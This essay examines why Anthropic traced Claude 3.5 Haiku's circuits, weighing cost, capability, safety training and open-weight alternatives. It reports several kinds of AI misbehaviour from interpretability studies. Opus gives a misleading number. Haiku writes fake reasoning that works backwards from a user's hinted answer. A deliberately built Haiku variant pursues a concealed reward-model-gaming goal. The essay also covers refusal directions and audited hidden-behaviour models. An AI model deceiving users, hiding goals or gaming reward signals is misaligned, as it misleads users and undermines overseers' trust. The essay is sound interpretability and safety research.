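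The graph pointed to a more innocent cause. Opus had already worked out the answer while reading the question, before it called the tool. When it wrote its reply, one mechanism used the tool's result and promoted 492, while another used the earlier calculation and promoted 491. The second was stronger, so Opus wrote 491. Features for deception and mistakes became active after it had given the corrected number, and Anthropic concluded that Opus then recognised its report as misleading. This is a useful result about a much more capable model than Haiku, and it came from investigating a real problem instead of a prompt chosen to demonstrate the method.

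These graphs did not use the original transcoders either. Anthropic built them with "weakly causal crosscoders", whose features read from one layer and help reconstruct the model's activity at that layer and later ones. Since each feature still writes to many layers, the parameter count should grow with depth much as before. So Anthropic doesn't seem to have reached Opus by finding a replacement that needed far less compute per feature. The system card's short description of the method doesn't include the number of features or the compute used to train the crosscoders.

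Anthropic later traced Opus 4.6, so cost was not a permanent barrier to tracing larger Claude models. This is weaker evidence about the original choice, because the Opus work came nearly a year after the Haiku papers. By then Anthropic had more experience with the method and a practical use for it in safety testing. A company may reasonably refuse to spend several million dollars on an unproven method, then agree once the method has worked on a smaller model.

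### Which alternatives cost rules out

Compute requirements are no reason to prefer Haiku to the 18-layer model or to open-weight models in general. Training a transcoder of the size Anthropic suggested for the 9B Gemma would have taken one thirty-second of the compute of the illustrative Haiku run, mostly because the transcoder is smaller. With 30 million features and 16 billion tokens, an open-weight model of Haiku's shape would require as much compute as Haiku, and the largest open-weight models would require more.

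Cost counts against the larger Claude models, but the figures are not high enough to show that Anthropic couldn't have traced Sonnet. Tracing it at three times the cost of Haiku looks affordable for a company that was training frontier models. With twice the features and tokens, the larger shape would cost twelve times as much as Haiku, which looks hard to justify for a first attempt.

The cost argument is more convincing when it is about time and repeated attempts. In 2024 nobody at Anthropic could be sure that cross-layer transcoders would work on a commercial model, and the team had to find good settings by trial and error. With Haiku, it had room for more mistakes and got the results of each run sooner. This would have made Haiku the sensible Claude model to start with even if Anthropic had been able to pay for Sonnet.

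## What Claude 3.5 Haiku showed that the 18-layer model did not

The 18-layer model's simplicity helps explain the move to Haiku, which cost more to study, but the small model could do more than one might expect. While developing the method, Ameisen and colleagues made graphs for prompts such as "7 14 21 28 35" (the next number is 42), "Mexico:peso :: Europe:" (euro) and a French sentence that needs the name of the season after spring. The 18-layer model also gets almost all two-digit additions right.

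The researchers published results from both models for only a few behaviours. Those comparisons are the best evidence of what Haiku added, but they don't all support the same conclusion.

### Measurements on the 18-layer model

Most of the case studies are of Haiku, but the measurements of how well the method works come mostly from the 18-layer model. Graphs take a lot of compute to make, so even on the small model the main test set had only 260 prompts, each a short passage from the Pile, a public collection of text.

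The team used these prompts to compare cross-layer transcoders with per-layer ones. The completeness score measures how much of the input to the important nodes comes from features and tokens instead of error nodes. The replacement score is stricter, and measures how much of the influence on the output a researcher can trace back to the prompt. On "Examiner interviews are available via", which continues with "telephone", completeness was 0.80 for cross-layer and 0.78 for per-layer transcoders, but their replacement scores were 0.61 and 0.37. Per-layer graphs have longer chains, so a missing feature can break them in more places. Over the whole test set, moving to cross-layer transcoders improved these scores the most, and adding features brought large but diminishing gains.

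In another test, the researchers switched off every feature in a graph, one at a time, and recorded how later features changed in the real model. Across 20 prompts, the rank correlation between a feature's influence in the graph and the measured change was 0.72. A correlation of 1 would mean the graph ranked all the effects in the right order. So a strong influence in the graph usually goes with a strong effect in the model, although the correlation is little evidence that the graph gets the size of the effect right.

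These results, together with the replacement model's 50% match on next tokens, are reasonable evidence that the method works on the 18-layer model. The evidence on Haiku instead comes mostly from interventions that confirm the main steps in a chosen case study. Trusting the Haiku graphs because of the 18-layer model's scores means assuming that those scores carry over to a larger model, where they may well be lower.

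### Adding 36 and 59

Addition allows the clearest comparison because the team traced the same problem, "calc: 36+59=", in both models. It is also a rare case where researchers can describe a feature completely. The team ran all 10,000 addition problems with two numbers from 0 to 99 and plotted where each feature was active. A feature that depends on the sum appears as diagonal stripes, and one that depends on the last digits as a grid.

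Haiku works out the answer along two main paths at once. One path estimates the size of the answer, with features for a number near 36 and a number near 60 leading to a feature for a sum near 92. The other path handles only the last digit, with features for a number ending in 6 and a number ending in 9 leading to features for a sum ending in 5. Together, the two paths promote 95, the closest number to 92 that ends in 5.

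Each path goes through what Ameisen and colleagues call lookup table features, which respond to a particular combination of inputs, such as one number ending in 6 and the other in 9. The model needs a step like this because of how a single feature adds up its inputs. Write f(x, y) for the total input to a feature on the problem x + y. If the feature reads the two numbers directly, its input is one amount that depends on x plus another that depends on y. It follows that:

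f(1, 4) + f(2, 3) = f(1, 3) + f(2, 4)

Suppose a feature detects "the sum is 5", so it is active on both 1 + 4 and 2 + 3. Both terms on the left are then above the feature's threshold, so at least one term on the right must be above it too. The feature will therefore respond to 1 + 3 or to 2 + 4, which don't add up to 5. A lookup feature avoids this problem by detecting only one combination, and a later feature can then take input from the lookup features for all combinations with the same result. In Haiku, features for "say a number ending in 5" receive input from the features for 6 + 9 and for 7 + 8.

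Interventions mostly confirmed this account. When the researchers suppressed the features for a number ending in 6, Haiku confidently answered 98, keeping the tens digit and taking the last digit from 9 + 9. Suppressing the rough-size features weakened the size path but did not affect the last-digit path. But when the researchers suppressed the features for a number ending in 9, Haiku answered 91. By the same reasoning, the expected answer was 92 (from 6 + 6), so the account is incomplete.

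The 18-layer model has families of features similar to Haiku's, but they are less precise. It got 98.6% of the problems right, while Haiku got 100%. If the test covered all 10,000 problems, the 18-layer model made about 140 mistakes. Ameisen and colleagues suggest that its imprecise features may explain them.

The small model also does much better when "calc:" comes before the problem, while Haiku doesn't need the prefix. This difference may have more to do with training than with arithmetic ability. For a model trained only to continue text, "36+59=" could come from many kinds of document, and the prefix probably helps the model identify which kind. Finetuning has already trained Haiku to treat a typed sum as a likely request for the answer.

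So addition is weak evidence that the 18-layer model was too simple. That model used much the same method as Haiku and was nearly as accurate. Haiku's main advantage was that its features were easier to interpret.

Haiku also uses its addition features outside arithmetic problems. Lindsey and colleagues found that the lookup feature for 6 + 9 is active on tables of astronomical measurements, where Haiku has to predict the minute at which an observation ends. It is also active on some academic citations, including one where Haiku predicts the publication year of volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*. The journal began around 1960, so the year is 1959 + 36, or 1995. When the researchers replaced the 6 + 9 feature with the one for 9 + 9, Haiku's prediction changed to 1998.

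Haiku can also use a sum as an intermediate result. On the line of code "assert (4 + 5) * 3 ==", the features for 4 + 5 push towards the answer 9 by default. Other features detect that the expression has another step, and Haiku correctly answers 27.

Lindsey and colleagues write that this reuse of addition features "appears to have emerged with model scale". That may be right, but all their examples come from Haiku. The 18-layer model also has lookup features, and a natural check would have been to see whether the same feature is active when it processes tables and citations.

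### Features shared between languages

The researchers did publish a measured difference between the models for features shared between languages. They began by asking Haiku for the opposite of "small" in English, French and Chinese. The three graphs have much the same shape. Features for "small" and "opposite" lead to features for "large", and separate features for the language of the prompt determine the language of the answer. Of the 27 features in the groups that the researchers labelled multilingual, 20 were active on all three prompts.

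The researchers then replaced the "opposite" features with "synonym" features taken from an English prompt, and Haiku produced a synonym of "small" in whichever language it was using. This was a large intervention, because the replacement features had to be six times as strong as normal, but the result would still be hard to explain if Haiku handled each language separately.

To find out how common this sharing is, Lindsey and colleagues took paragraphs on many topics and had Claude translate them into French and Chinese. For each paragraph and its translation, they recorded which features were active anywhere in the text. If A is the set of active features for one version and B is the set for the other, the overlap is:

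overlap = (features in both A and B) / (features in A or B or both)

If each version activates 1,000 features and they share 400, the overlap is 400/1,600, or 25%. If they share 200, it falls to 200/1,800, or 11%. Unrelated paragraphs also share some features, such as those for punctuation, so the researchers used the overlap between unrelated paragraphs in the same two languages as a baseline.

In both models, the overlap was low in the early and late layers and higher in the middle. This makes sense if the early layers read words in a particular language and the late layers write them. Haiku had more overlap than the smaller model, which is presumably the 18-layer one, though Lindsey and colleagues don't describe it further here. The difference was especially large between English and Chinese and between French and Chinese, pairs that don't share a script. Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts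 of a large language model* (2025), a summary for general readers, says the proportion of shared features in Haiku was more than twice that in the smaller model, and attributes the increase to scale.

This is a large gap, but the score is sensitive to how researchers measure it. In a note in Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2025), Jermyn and Gurnee reported that the overlap rises as the text gets longer. One possible reason was that longer texts activate more features by accident. To test this, they compared the first and last sentences of paragraphs in English and French. The translated sentences overlapped more at the end than at the start, while unrelated sentences overlapped less. Accidental activity should have affected first and last sentences about equally, so they concluded that the model builds a fuller representation of the meaning as it processes more text. They present this result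 as preliminary. It supports the basic test, but it also means that a comparison between models is only fair on texts of the same length.

Haiku's transcoder also has more features active at each token, which could raise the overlap by chance. The baseline of unrelated paragraphs helps control for this, although it isn't clear whether Anthropic subtracted it before reporting "more than twice". The transcoder's larger size probably lowers the overlap, because larger transcoders tend to learn narrower features. A feature that covers "large" in every language could split into several, each covering only some languages. If so, Haiku's larger transcoder would have made the model look less multilingual than it is.

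### Planning a rhyme

The case studies also include behaviour that the small model may not have had at all. Lindsey and colleagues asked Haiku for a rhyming couplet starting with "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", and Haiku continued "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". They found features for "rabbit" and "habit" active on the line break, before Haiku had written any of the second line. They had expected Haiku to look for a rhyme only when it reached the end of the second line.

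Suppressing the "rabbit" features made Haiku write a different line that ended in "habit". The planned word also affected the words before it. For example, the "rabbit" features helped produce the "like" in "like a starving rabbit". When the researchers injected a planned word into 25 other poems, Haiku ended its line with that word 70% of the time.

Neither paper reports the same experiment on the 18-layer model, so the evidence that it would have failed comes from other models. In *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale*, Hanna and Ameisen (2026) traced five models from Alibaba's Qwen-3 family, ranging from 0.6 billion to 14 billion parameters. One task was to continue "Someone who handles financial records is". The right next word is "an", but only if the model is already going to output "accountant" after it. The two smallest models always produced "a". The largest produced "an" in more than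 80% of the cases that called for it, and suppressing its features for the planned word made it do worse.

Rhyming couplets were harder, and the largest Qwen model produced a proper rhyme only about 60% of the time. It seemed to select a rhyming sound at the end of the first line, since changing the features for that sound often changed the rhyme. But the new second line was no better suited to the new rhyme than the original line was, so Hanna and Ameisen found little sign of the backward planning that Haiku showed in the rabbit couplet.

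*Where's the Plan?* (2026) reports a similar trend in three families of open-weight models. Its researchers trained probes, simple classifiers that read a model's internal activity, to predict the coming rhyme. They compared the accuracy of probes at the line break with that of probes at the first word of the new line. The line-break probes' advantage grew with model size, from 0.11 in the smallest Gemma 3 model to 0.38 in the largest. In the Qwen and Llama families, only the largest models showed a clear advantage. Probes are weaker evidence than interventions because they can find information that the model never uses.

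Planning is therefore the best support for the claim that the 18-layer model was too simple. That model has fewer layers than the 2-billion-parameter Gemma 2, and even Qwen models several times Gemma's size struggled to plan two words ahead. But the Dallas example may not have needed a model as capable as Haiku, since Hanna and Ameisen note that the same small Gemma has circuits for multi-step reasoning that look similar to Claude's.

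### The price of a more capable model

The team got richer behaviour from Haiku, but a less accurate copy of the model to study it with. Ameisen and colleagues give these figures for the largest transcoder on each model:

| | 18-layer model | Claude 3.5 Haiku |
|---|---|---|
| Features | 10 million | 30 million |
| Training tokens | about 3 billion | about 16 billion |
| Training text | pretraining only | pretraining and finetuning |
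| Features active per token | 88 | 235 |
| Reconstruction error | 11.5% | 21.7% |

Reconstruction error measures how far the transcoder's output is from the true MLP output, averaged over layers, and a perfect copy has an error of 0%. Haiku's error was nearly twice the 18-layer model's, even though its transcoder had three times as many features, was trained on about five times as much text, and used 2.7 times as many features on each token. Each of these differences should have lowered the error, so Haiku's MLP outputs were evidently much harder to copy.

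A higher error means more of each graph ends in error nodes, and the larger number of active features makes the rest harder to read. At these rates, a 20-token prompt would have about 1,760 active features in the 18-layer model and 4,700 in Haiku before pruning. The number of possible arrows grows with the square of the number of active features, so Haiku would have about seven times as many arrows.

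Applying the same method to Claude 3.5 Sonnet would probably have made both problems worse. The natural remedy is a transcoder with more features, but a larger transcoder takes more compute to train and more work to interpret. Ameisen and colleagues wrote twelve prompts that Haiku completes with the word "during" and found no feature that was active on all of them. The features became less general as the transcoder got larger, so a researcher using a larger one has to find and group more of them by hand.

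Larger transcoders may also be slightly less faithful to how the model works. The researchers made the same changes in the 18-layer model and its local replacement, then compared the effects. The largest transcoders were a little worse at predicting the direction of the later effects and considerably worse at predicting their size. So a team could add features and get a lower reconstruction error without describing the model's mechanisms more accurately.

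The accuracy problem therefore seems a better argument against starting with Sonnet than the cost of computing. Anthropic could have paid for a larger transcoder, but the resulting graphs could well have been too incomplete to learn much from. Even Haiku's graphs gave satisfying insight on only about a quarter of prompts.

But two models are weak evidence about a third. The number of active features partly reflected the team's target, which was in the low hundreds. Haiku's transcoder had to handle conversations as well as ordinary text, and its error was still falling as the team added features. Haiku's graphs also had more gaps than the small model's yet produced more interesting findings, which weakens the case for ruling out larger models on these grounds.

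### What a fair comparison would need

Haiku differs from the 18-layer model in training as well as size, including the finetuning that turned it into an assistant. Anthropic attributed the difference in features shared between languages to size, but some of the other differences come from training. For example, the 18-layer model can't explain how it added two numbers, because it doesn't answer questions. Haiku does give an explanation, but it describes the carrying method taught in schools, which is not the method its graph shows. Size is probably not the main cause of Haiku's features for refusing harmful requests either.

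The training data could matter a good deal for the language result. *Tracing Multilingual Representations in LLMs with Cross-Layer Transcoders* (2025) reports that the overlap between English features and those of other languages rose from about 77% to 84% as the share of English in the training text went from 20% to 90%. The length of training may matter too. In *Crosscoding Through Time*, Bayazit, Mueller and Bosselut (2025) followed models with about a billion parameters through pretraining and found that features for particular words and languages gradually gave way to more universal ones, though the models stayed the same size.

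Differences between model families can also outweigh size. *Discovering Cross-Language Reasoning Invariance in LLMs with Geometry-Invariant Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) reports that the share of features common to several languages reached 62% in the later layers of a 1.7-billion-parameter Qwen model. In a 3-billion-parameter Llama model, it stayed between 4% and 6%. Anthropic hasn't published enough about the training of Haiku or the 18-layer model to show how much of the difference between them comes from factors other than size.

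A fair test of size would compare several models from one family, trained on the same mix of text, before finetuning. Hanna and Ameisen come fairly close with their five Qwen models. They used finetuned models in their main experiments but also tested versions that had not been finetuned.

The transcoders would also have to be comparable, and it isn't obvious whether that means having the same number of features or the same error. With the same number of features, the larger model's transcoder will probably miss more. If it has enough extra features to match the smaller model's error, its features will be narrower, which could lower the overlap between languages. The safest approach is to repeat the comparison with transcoders of several sizes and see whether the result holds. Anthropic was in a good position to do this because it had trained transcoders of several sizes on both models.

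*How Far Do Auto-Interpretation Labels Generalize* (Karne, 2026) controls several of these factors at once. Karne used sparse autoencoders with the same total number of features and similar numbers of active features on Gemma 3 models with 1, 12 and 27 billion parameters, and measured overlap with Anthropic's formula. The texts included Serbian, which uses both the Latin and Cyrillic alphabets, so Karne could change the alphabet without changing the words. This had only a modest effect in the largest model, where the average overlap between the two versions was 0.73. Anthropic's comparison of English and Chinese changes the language and the script together, so it can't show which of the two Haiku handles better than the smaller model.

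Researchers would have to choose the prompts as carefully as the models. They would need to pick them before looking at any graphs, run all of them on both models, and report how often each behaviour appears. For addition, they would need to test both models with and without the "calc:" prefix. For poetry, they would need to ask the 18-layer model for couplets and check for planned words at the line break, even if most of its couplets don't rhyme.

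Anthropic could separate the effects of size and finetuning by tracing Haiku before it was finetuned into an assistant. If that version shared as many features between languages as the finished Haiku, finetuning probably wouldn't explain the gap with the 18-layer model. If it needed the prefix "calc:" to add reliably, as the 18-layer model does, that would suggest the smaller model needs the prefix because it lacks assistant training, not because it is too small for arithmetic.

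## Behaviour that exists only in a safety-trained assistant

Haiku's "I don't know" answers and its refusals of harmful requests come more from finetuning than from size. This suggests another reason to prefer Haiku to the 18-layer model, which may have had no such behaviour to trace.

Studying behaviour that exists only in a safety-trained assistant would be a natural reason for a company interested in safety to choose Claude 3.5 Haiku, because refusals and hidden motives matter most in the assistant that customers talk to. Several of the case studies by Lindsey and colleagues would make little sense without a user asking an assistant for something. But this reason depends on finetuning having created the behaviour, which seems only partly true.

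### An unfamiliar name

Without the chat format, the markers that separate the user's words from the assistant's, Haiku still acts like a model that only continues text. Given "Michael Batkin plays the sport of", it continued with "Pickleball" and explained the game. That is a sensible continuation, since a sentence that starts this way nearly always ends with a sport. When the researchers put the question in chat format, Haiku apologised and said it couldn't find a definitive record of a sports figure with that name.

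In the graph for the apology, features for sports push Haiku towards naming a sport, but a group of "can't answer" features outweighs them. The "can't answer" features are active when the assistant has too little information or disputes the premise of a question. They receive input directly from features that are active on any prompt in chat format, so Haiku's default as an assistant is to decline. Features for unfamiliar names also push it towards declining. They too seem to be on by default, because a general feature for first names helps activate them.

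A familiar name turns off the default "can't answer" features. When the researchers asked Haiku about Michael Jordan, features for known people and known answers suppressed this group, and Haiku answered "Basketball".

Interventions supported most of this account. When the researchers activated the "known answer" features on the Batkin question, Haiku named a seemingly random sport, sometimes chess. When they suppressed the same features on the Jordan question, it sometimes answered with words such as "Hypothetical". Contrary to the account, activating the "unknown name" features on the Jordan question did not make Haiku decline. The interventions also had to be very strong compared with the features' normal activity. Lindsey and colleagues conclude that they have found only part of the mechanism.

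The same features help explain a real mistake. When asked for a paper by Andrej Karpathy, a well-known AI researcher, Haiku named a famous paper that he didn't write. When asked the same about Josh Batson, one of the researchers on the Haiku study, it said it couldn't confidently name one. The "known answer" features were weakly active for Karpathy and inactive for Batson, and suppressing them strongly enough on the Karpathy question made Haiku decline. Haiku seems to have recognised Karpathy's name and taken that as a sign that it could name one of his papers. A model that only continues text would probably have guessed in both cases, so there would have been no decision about whether to answer, and no such mistake to explain.

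However, some of this mechanism probably existed before finetuning. *Do I Know This Entity?* (Ferrando, Obeso et al., 2024) used sparse autoencoders trained on the pretrained version of Gemma 2, which had not been finetuned for chat. One feature was active on things the model could recall facts about, such as LeBron James and the film *12 Angry Men*. Another was active on the misspelt "Michael Joordan" and the invented film "20 Angry Men".

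These features also affected the chat version of Gemma. When the researchers strengthened the unknown-entity feature, the 2-billion-parameter model refused to answer nearly all of 100 questions about unfamiliar people, films, cities and songs. When they strengthened the known-entity feature, the model made up facts about a basketball player who doesn't exist. They concluded that finetuning had repurposed an existing mechanism.

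So the 18-layer model may well have features for unfamiliar names, but it lacks the habit of declining to answer in response to them. A pretrained model's ignorance can show in other ways, such as lower confidence. *Entity recognition feature steering in Gemma 2 2B*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, reports that when Gemma completed the sentence about Michael Batkin without chat formatting, its top guess was golf, at 12.1%. For Michael Jordan, it was basketball, at 72.8%. Researchers could trace that difference in confidence in the 18-layer model too, but they would learn little about why an assistant admits ignorance to one user and invents a paper for another.

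### Refusing harmful requests

Lindsey and colleagues began their study of refusals with a request that needs a small inference. Haiku will write an advertisement for cleaning with bleach or with ammonia, but not with both, because the mixture produces a toxic gas. Its refusals usually begin with "I", so the researchers traced that first word as a stand-in for the decision to refuse.

A trained transcoder can be used to estimate how strongly its features influence each other across all prompts, as well as on a single prompt. To find a more general pattern, the researchers picked a feature for harmful requests and traced these connections backwards to see which features fed into it. They also made graphs for 200 harmful prompts and found several dozen features that were consistently influential when Haiku refused.

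Some features represent a specific danger, such as a backdoor in a computer system, and are mostly active in the kind of ordinary text used for pretraining. These feed into other features that are active on many sorts of harmful request, typically only in conversations with an assistant. The researchers also noticed that transcoders trained only on pretraining text had very few features for refusal. They suggest that a model learns about many separate harms in pretraining, and that finetuning then connects these to a general idea of a harmful request, which triggers the refusal.

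If a transcoder's training text contains few refusals, the transcoder is unlikely to learn features for them, even if the model has such features. The shortage of refusal features therefore shows that researchers need chat data to study refusals, but it doesn't show that finetuning created those features. Tracing the version of Haiku from before finetuning would be a better test here too, provided that the transcoder's training text included conversations.

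Lindsey and colleagues also traced a jailbreak that partly worked on Haiku, a study that needed a model with safety training.

Pretrained models also sometimes refuse harmful requests. *Base LLMs refuse too*, a 2024 post on the forum LessWrong, describes a test of three open-weight models with 100 harmful requests. On average, the pretrained versions refused 48% of them and the chat versions refused 90%. In two of the models, refusals seemed to depend on much the same internal representation before and after finetuning. Finetuning changed more in the third, LLaMA 1, whose pretrained version gave short, blunt refusals and sometimes claimed not to understand the request.

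LLaMA 1 refused about half of the requests even though its training text predates ChatGPT, so chatbot output in the pretraining data does not seem to be the only cause of refusals. Several readers of the post had doubted that the models were purely pretrained, because newer models' pretraining data includes such output. Pythia, an older model trained on the Pile, refused 13% of requests, though much of its output was nonsense. Text on the internet contains many examples of people declining to help, and a model can reasonably predict that a character labelled "assistant" will do the same.

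The 18-layer model might therefore have refused sometimes if the researchers had formatted their prompts as conversations. It would still have been a poor subject, because Anthropic wanted to explain the refusals that customers see, and an occasional refusal from a model imitating a transcript could have a different cause.

### A model with a hidden goal

The study of hidden goals is the clearest case of finetuning changing what a model does, because researchers made the change deliberately. Marks and colleagues, also at Anthropic, built the variant of Haiku for an earlier project. They wanted it to have a hidden goal of getting high scores from its reward model, the system that scores a language model's answers during finetuning.

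Anthropic researchers first trained a variant of Claude 3.5 Haiku on fictional documents about an Oxford study that found odd biases in reward models, such as giving recipes higher scores when they include chocolate. Then they finetuned the variant to exploit many of these biases and penalised it for mentioning them. It also exploited biases it had only read about, so it had apparently learned a general strategy of seeking high scores from reward models.

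Lindsey and colleagues trained a transcoder with 10 million features on this variant, using only pretraining text and the fictional documents. One feature represented the biases, and in ordinary text it was active almost exclusively on passages about the invented study. They then gave the model 100 short questions and statements on various subjects. The feature was active on all 100 in chat format, but on only one without it. That one was a request for a poem about a rainy day in Paris, and one of the biases concerns poems.

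Finetuning had apparently tied the biases to the role of the assistant, whatever the conversation was about. The researchers found five more features that seemed related to the biases and were much more active in chat format than outside it. They then suppressed the bias features in three conversations:

| User's request | Biased behaviour | Effect of suppressing the bias features |
|---|---|---|
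| A one-line poem | Adds a verse about the poem itself | Probability of the extra verse falls from about 48% to 12% |
| A list of top law schools | Tells the user to call the emergency number 911, or to vote | The two rates fall from 42% to 6% and from 56% to 0% |
| The best ingredient for soup | "Chocolate" | Answer changes to "vegetables" |

The chocolate case was less clear-cut than the other two, because most of the push towards "chocolate" came from features for recipes in general and bypassed the bias features. Marks and colleagues had trained this bias directly, and the variant seems to have learned a fixed habit as well as the general strategy.

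Nobody could have found this in a model that had only been pretrained, since such a model has no assistant role for the biases to be tied to. But the variant was built as a test case, so the results are not evidence that the version of Haiku that customers used had a hidden goal. Lindsey and colleagues also knew the goal before they started. The study shows that circuit tracing can explain how a known goal affects an answer, which is easier than discovering an unknown one.

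The hidden-goal study is also only a modest reason to choose Haiku. Marks and colleagues could have given the same goal to another model, as long as they could finetune it and it was capable enough to learn the strategy.

### Working backwards from a hint

In the study of Haiku's written reasoning, the researchers gave it a problem that involved multiplying the cosine of 23,423 by 5, which Haiku can't compute directly. They added that the user had worked the problem out by hand and got 4. Haiku wrote out its steps as if calculating forwards and gave the cosine as 0.8. The graph shows that it got 0.8 by dividing the user's 4 by 5.

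Suppressing the features for "4", "5" or "divide by 5" moved Haiku's answer away from 0.8. When the researchers changed the user's suggested answer, Haiku's reasoning changed to reach the new answer. On an easier problem that required the square root of 0.64, Haiku did the real calculation and got the correct answer whatever the user suggested.

This behaviour is worrying in an assistant because a user who reads the steps would think that Haiku had confirmed the result. It is less clear that finetuning caused it. Lindsey and colleagues suspect that features for flattering the user might be involved, but their graphs couldn't show why Haiku attended to the hint. A pretrained model might do something similar when it continues a worked solution whose final answer appears earlier in the text. The example requires a model that can write plausible mathematical steps, so it may depend as much on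 ability as on safety training.

### The same behaviour in open-weight assistants

Anthropic could have traced many finetuned assistants other than Haiku. Companies had released open-weight models with chat versions that refuse harmful requests and sometimes reply "I don't know". Other researchers were already studying both behaviours when Anthropic published its results, which Lindsey and colleagues present as partly confirming that earlier work.

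The best-known study of refusals is *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction* (Arditi, Obeso and colleagues, 2024), which covers 13 open-weight chat models with up to 72 billion parameters. Each model had a single direction in the residual stream that largely controlled whether it refused. Adding this direction made the model refuse even harmless requests, and removing it stopped the model from reliably refusing harmful ones. Finding the direction takes far less work than training a transcoder.

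Lindsey and colleagues found a more complicated mechanism in Haiku, with many refusal features in several loose groups, and later work found similar complexity in other models. *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (2026) finds that 11 sets of refusals have distinct directions but share a core of features. Refusals on safety grounds are more like each other than like refusals for lack of ability. *Minionese* (2026), a study of safety across languages, describes work by Zhao and colleagues that separates a direction for harmfulness from a direction for refusal. This separation resembles the two steps in Haiku, where recognising a harm leads to a general decision to refuse.

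Other models also provide evidence that finetuning adds features. *Overcoming Sparsity Artifacts in Crosscoders to Interpret Chat-Tuning* (2025) identifies features specific to a model's chat version. Some are active when the model has refused a request, others when the user has given false information or when the model lacks access to information it needs. So the idea that an assistant has features a pretrained model lacks is fairly well supported, but researchers could have tested it on models other than Haiku.

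Open-weight models are less consistent at admitting ignorance. *The Commit-Abstain Circuit* (Nguyen, Xu and colleagues, 2026) tested ten chat models with 3 to 14 billion parameters on questions that had no definite answer or lacked the necessary information. Just before each model began to write, the researchers compared its scores for the most likely first word of an answer and the most likely first word of an admission of ignorance. On average, the models leaned towards answering 27% of the unanswerable questions, with rates from 11% for a Qwen model to 41% for a Gemma model.

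The models did carry information about which questions were unanswerable. The parts that pushed towards answering were mostly in earlier layers, and the parts that pushed towards declining came later and were often too weak to reverse the decision. Haiku's graphs suggest that it does nearly the opposite, declining by default unless a familiar name overrides this. That could mean Anthropic trained Haiku differently. But the two groups used different kinds of question, and Nguyen and colleagues traced whole attention heads and MLP layers instead of features, so the contrast is only suggestive.

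Some open-weight models would have been nearly useless for this case study. *Does Bielik Know What It Doesn't Know?* (2026) reports that only two of the Bielik models' 2,520 answers were "I don't know", even though the models' internal activity separated familiar from unfamiliar names almost perfectly. Gemma 2 was more promising. *Does the Model Use the Feature?* (Che and Li, 2026) found that its 2-billion-parameter chat model declined 33% of questions about unfamiliar entities without any intervention.

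Che and Li also raise doubts about the features that Ferrando and colleagues had found. Strengthening the unknown-entity feature by the same amount as in the original study raised the share of questions Gemma declined from 33% to 79%, but this required adding a vector about twice as large as the residual stream. When Che and Li instead set the feature to a high value within its normal range at the name, the share rose by only 1.5 percentage points, which could easily be chance. The same kind of test detected a large effect for a refusal direction like the one in Arditi and colleagues, so it was sensitive enough to detect some effects.

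Forcing a feature far above its normal level can change a behaviour even if the model hardly uses that feature otherwise. The Haiku study has this problem too, because its interventions on unfamiliar names needed unusually high strengths. Its graphs describe in more detail how the features interact, but the interventions alone don't show that this description covers most of what happens when Haiku declines.

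Even the hidden-goal study now has an open version. In December 2025, Sheshadri, Gupta and colleagues, in *Open Source Replication of the Auditing Game Model Organism*, gave the same goal to Llama 3.3 70B and released the model with its training data. They used an existing sparse autoencoder, trained on the original Llama, and found a feature that was active where the model exploited the biases. The feature was also active on chemistry and other technical text, and they weren't sure it would have helped an investigator who didn't know the goal.

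In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) released 56 models with 14 kinds of hidden behaviour. Anthropic describes a second set built on Qwen3-32B. These models came too late for the circuit-tracing team to use in March 2025, but they show that a hidden-goal study doesn't need a Claude model.

### Whether Haiku's safety training was special

Lindsey and colleagues think the directions that earlier work found in open-weight assistants may represent harm in general more than a decision to refuse. They add in a note that Haiku may simply have "stronger safety training than previously studied models", so researchers would have to intervene earlier in its processing to prevent a refusal. Arditi and colleagues caution that their own finding might not extend to proprietary models.

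If that is right, Haiku could have refusal mechanisms that are weak or missing in Gemma and Llama, and tracing it would be worth the extra effort. But Lindsey and colleagues offer this only as a possible explanation for a difference between their results and earlier ones. They don't measure the strength of Haiku's safety training or compare it with an open-weight model under the same interventions. Their explanation is a reason to be curious about Haiku, but it is fairly weak support for the idea that an open-weight assistant would have been unsuitable.

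Anthropic may have cared about how Claude in particular refuses requests, but that would be a reason to trace one of its own products even if Gemma's safety training were as strong as Claude's.

The 18-layer model had no safety training, so as it stood it could not be used to study refusals or admitted ignorance. Anthropic could have finetuned it into an assistant, which would have been an easy way to watch refusal features form. But it would probably have been a bad assistant that nobody used, and the team would still have had to show that the findings applied to Claude.

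Safety training doesn't explain why Anthropic chose Haiku over a larger Claude, since Claude 3.5 Sonnet had it too. The remark about stronger safety training compares Haiku with models that other researchers had studied, not with Sonnet, and nothing in the case studies suggests that Haiku's training made it better than Sonnet for studying refusals.

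## Why Anthropic did not use an open-weight model

Open-weight assistants can refuse harmful requests and admit ignorance, so safety training doesn't explain why Anthropic passed them over. A model built in-house could also offer access to its parameters, access to its training data, and tools and colleagues already set up to work with it. Open-weight models come with their parameters, and some developers also publish part of the training data. Neither March 2025 paper says that any of these advantages decided the choice, so the best available evidence is how much each one helped the team.

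### Parameters, data and colleagues

Circuit tracing requires access to a model's parameters, because researchers have to record the model's activity at every layer and then change that activity in experiments. This requirement would have ruled out another company's closed model, but not open-weight models such as Gemma or Llama.

Access to training data is a better reason to prefer Haiku. Anthropic trained Haiku's transcoder on a mix of pretraining and finetuning data, which helped it learn features for refusal. Companies that release a model's weights usually don't release its finetuning data, so Anthropic couldn't have reproduced that mix for most open-weight assistants.

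However, a transcoder can learn useful features from text other than the model's original training data. Goodfire's *Replicating Circuit Tracing for a Simple Known Mechanism* trained a cross-layer transcoder for GPT-2 Small on 100 million tokens of FineWeb, a public collection of web text. *Circuit Tracing in Vision–Language Models* (Yang, Xiong and colleagues, 2026) used public text, captioned photographs and questions about images to train per-layer transcoders for Gemma 3 4B, which accepts images as well as text. For an open assistant model, a team could have had the model write conversations and trained the transcoder on those. The transcoder would probably have been somewhat worse than one trained on the original data, but there is little reason to think it would have been useless.

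The papers also credit Anthropic's training and systems teams. The researchers could ask the people who finetuned Haiku how they had done it, while anyone studying Llama has to rely on what Meta has written. Anthropic also presumably had software for running Claude models on its own cluster and saving their activity. It is fairly safe to infer that these advantages made Haiku a sensible model to start with.

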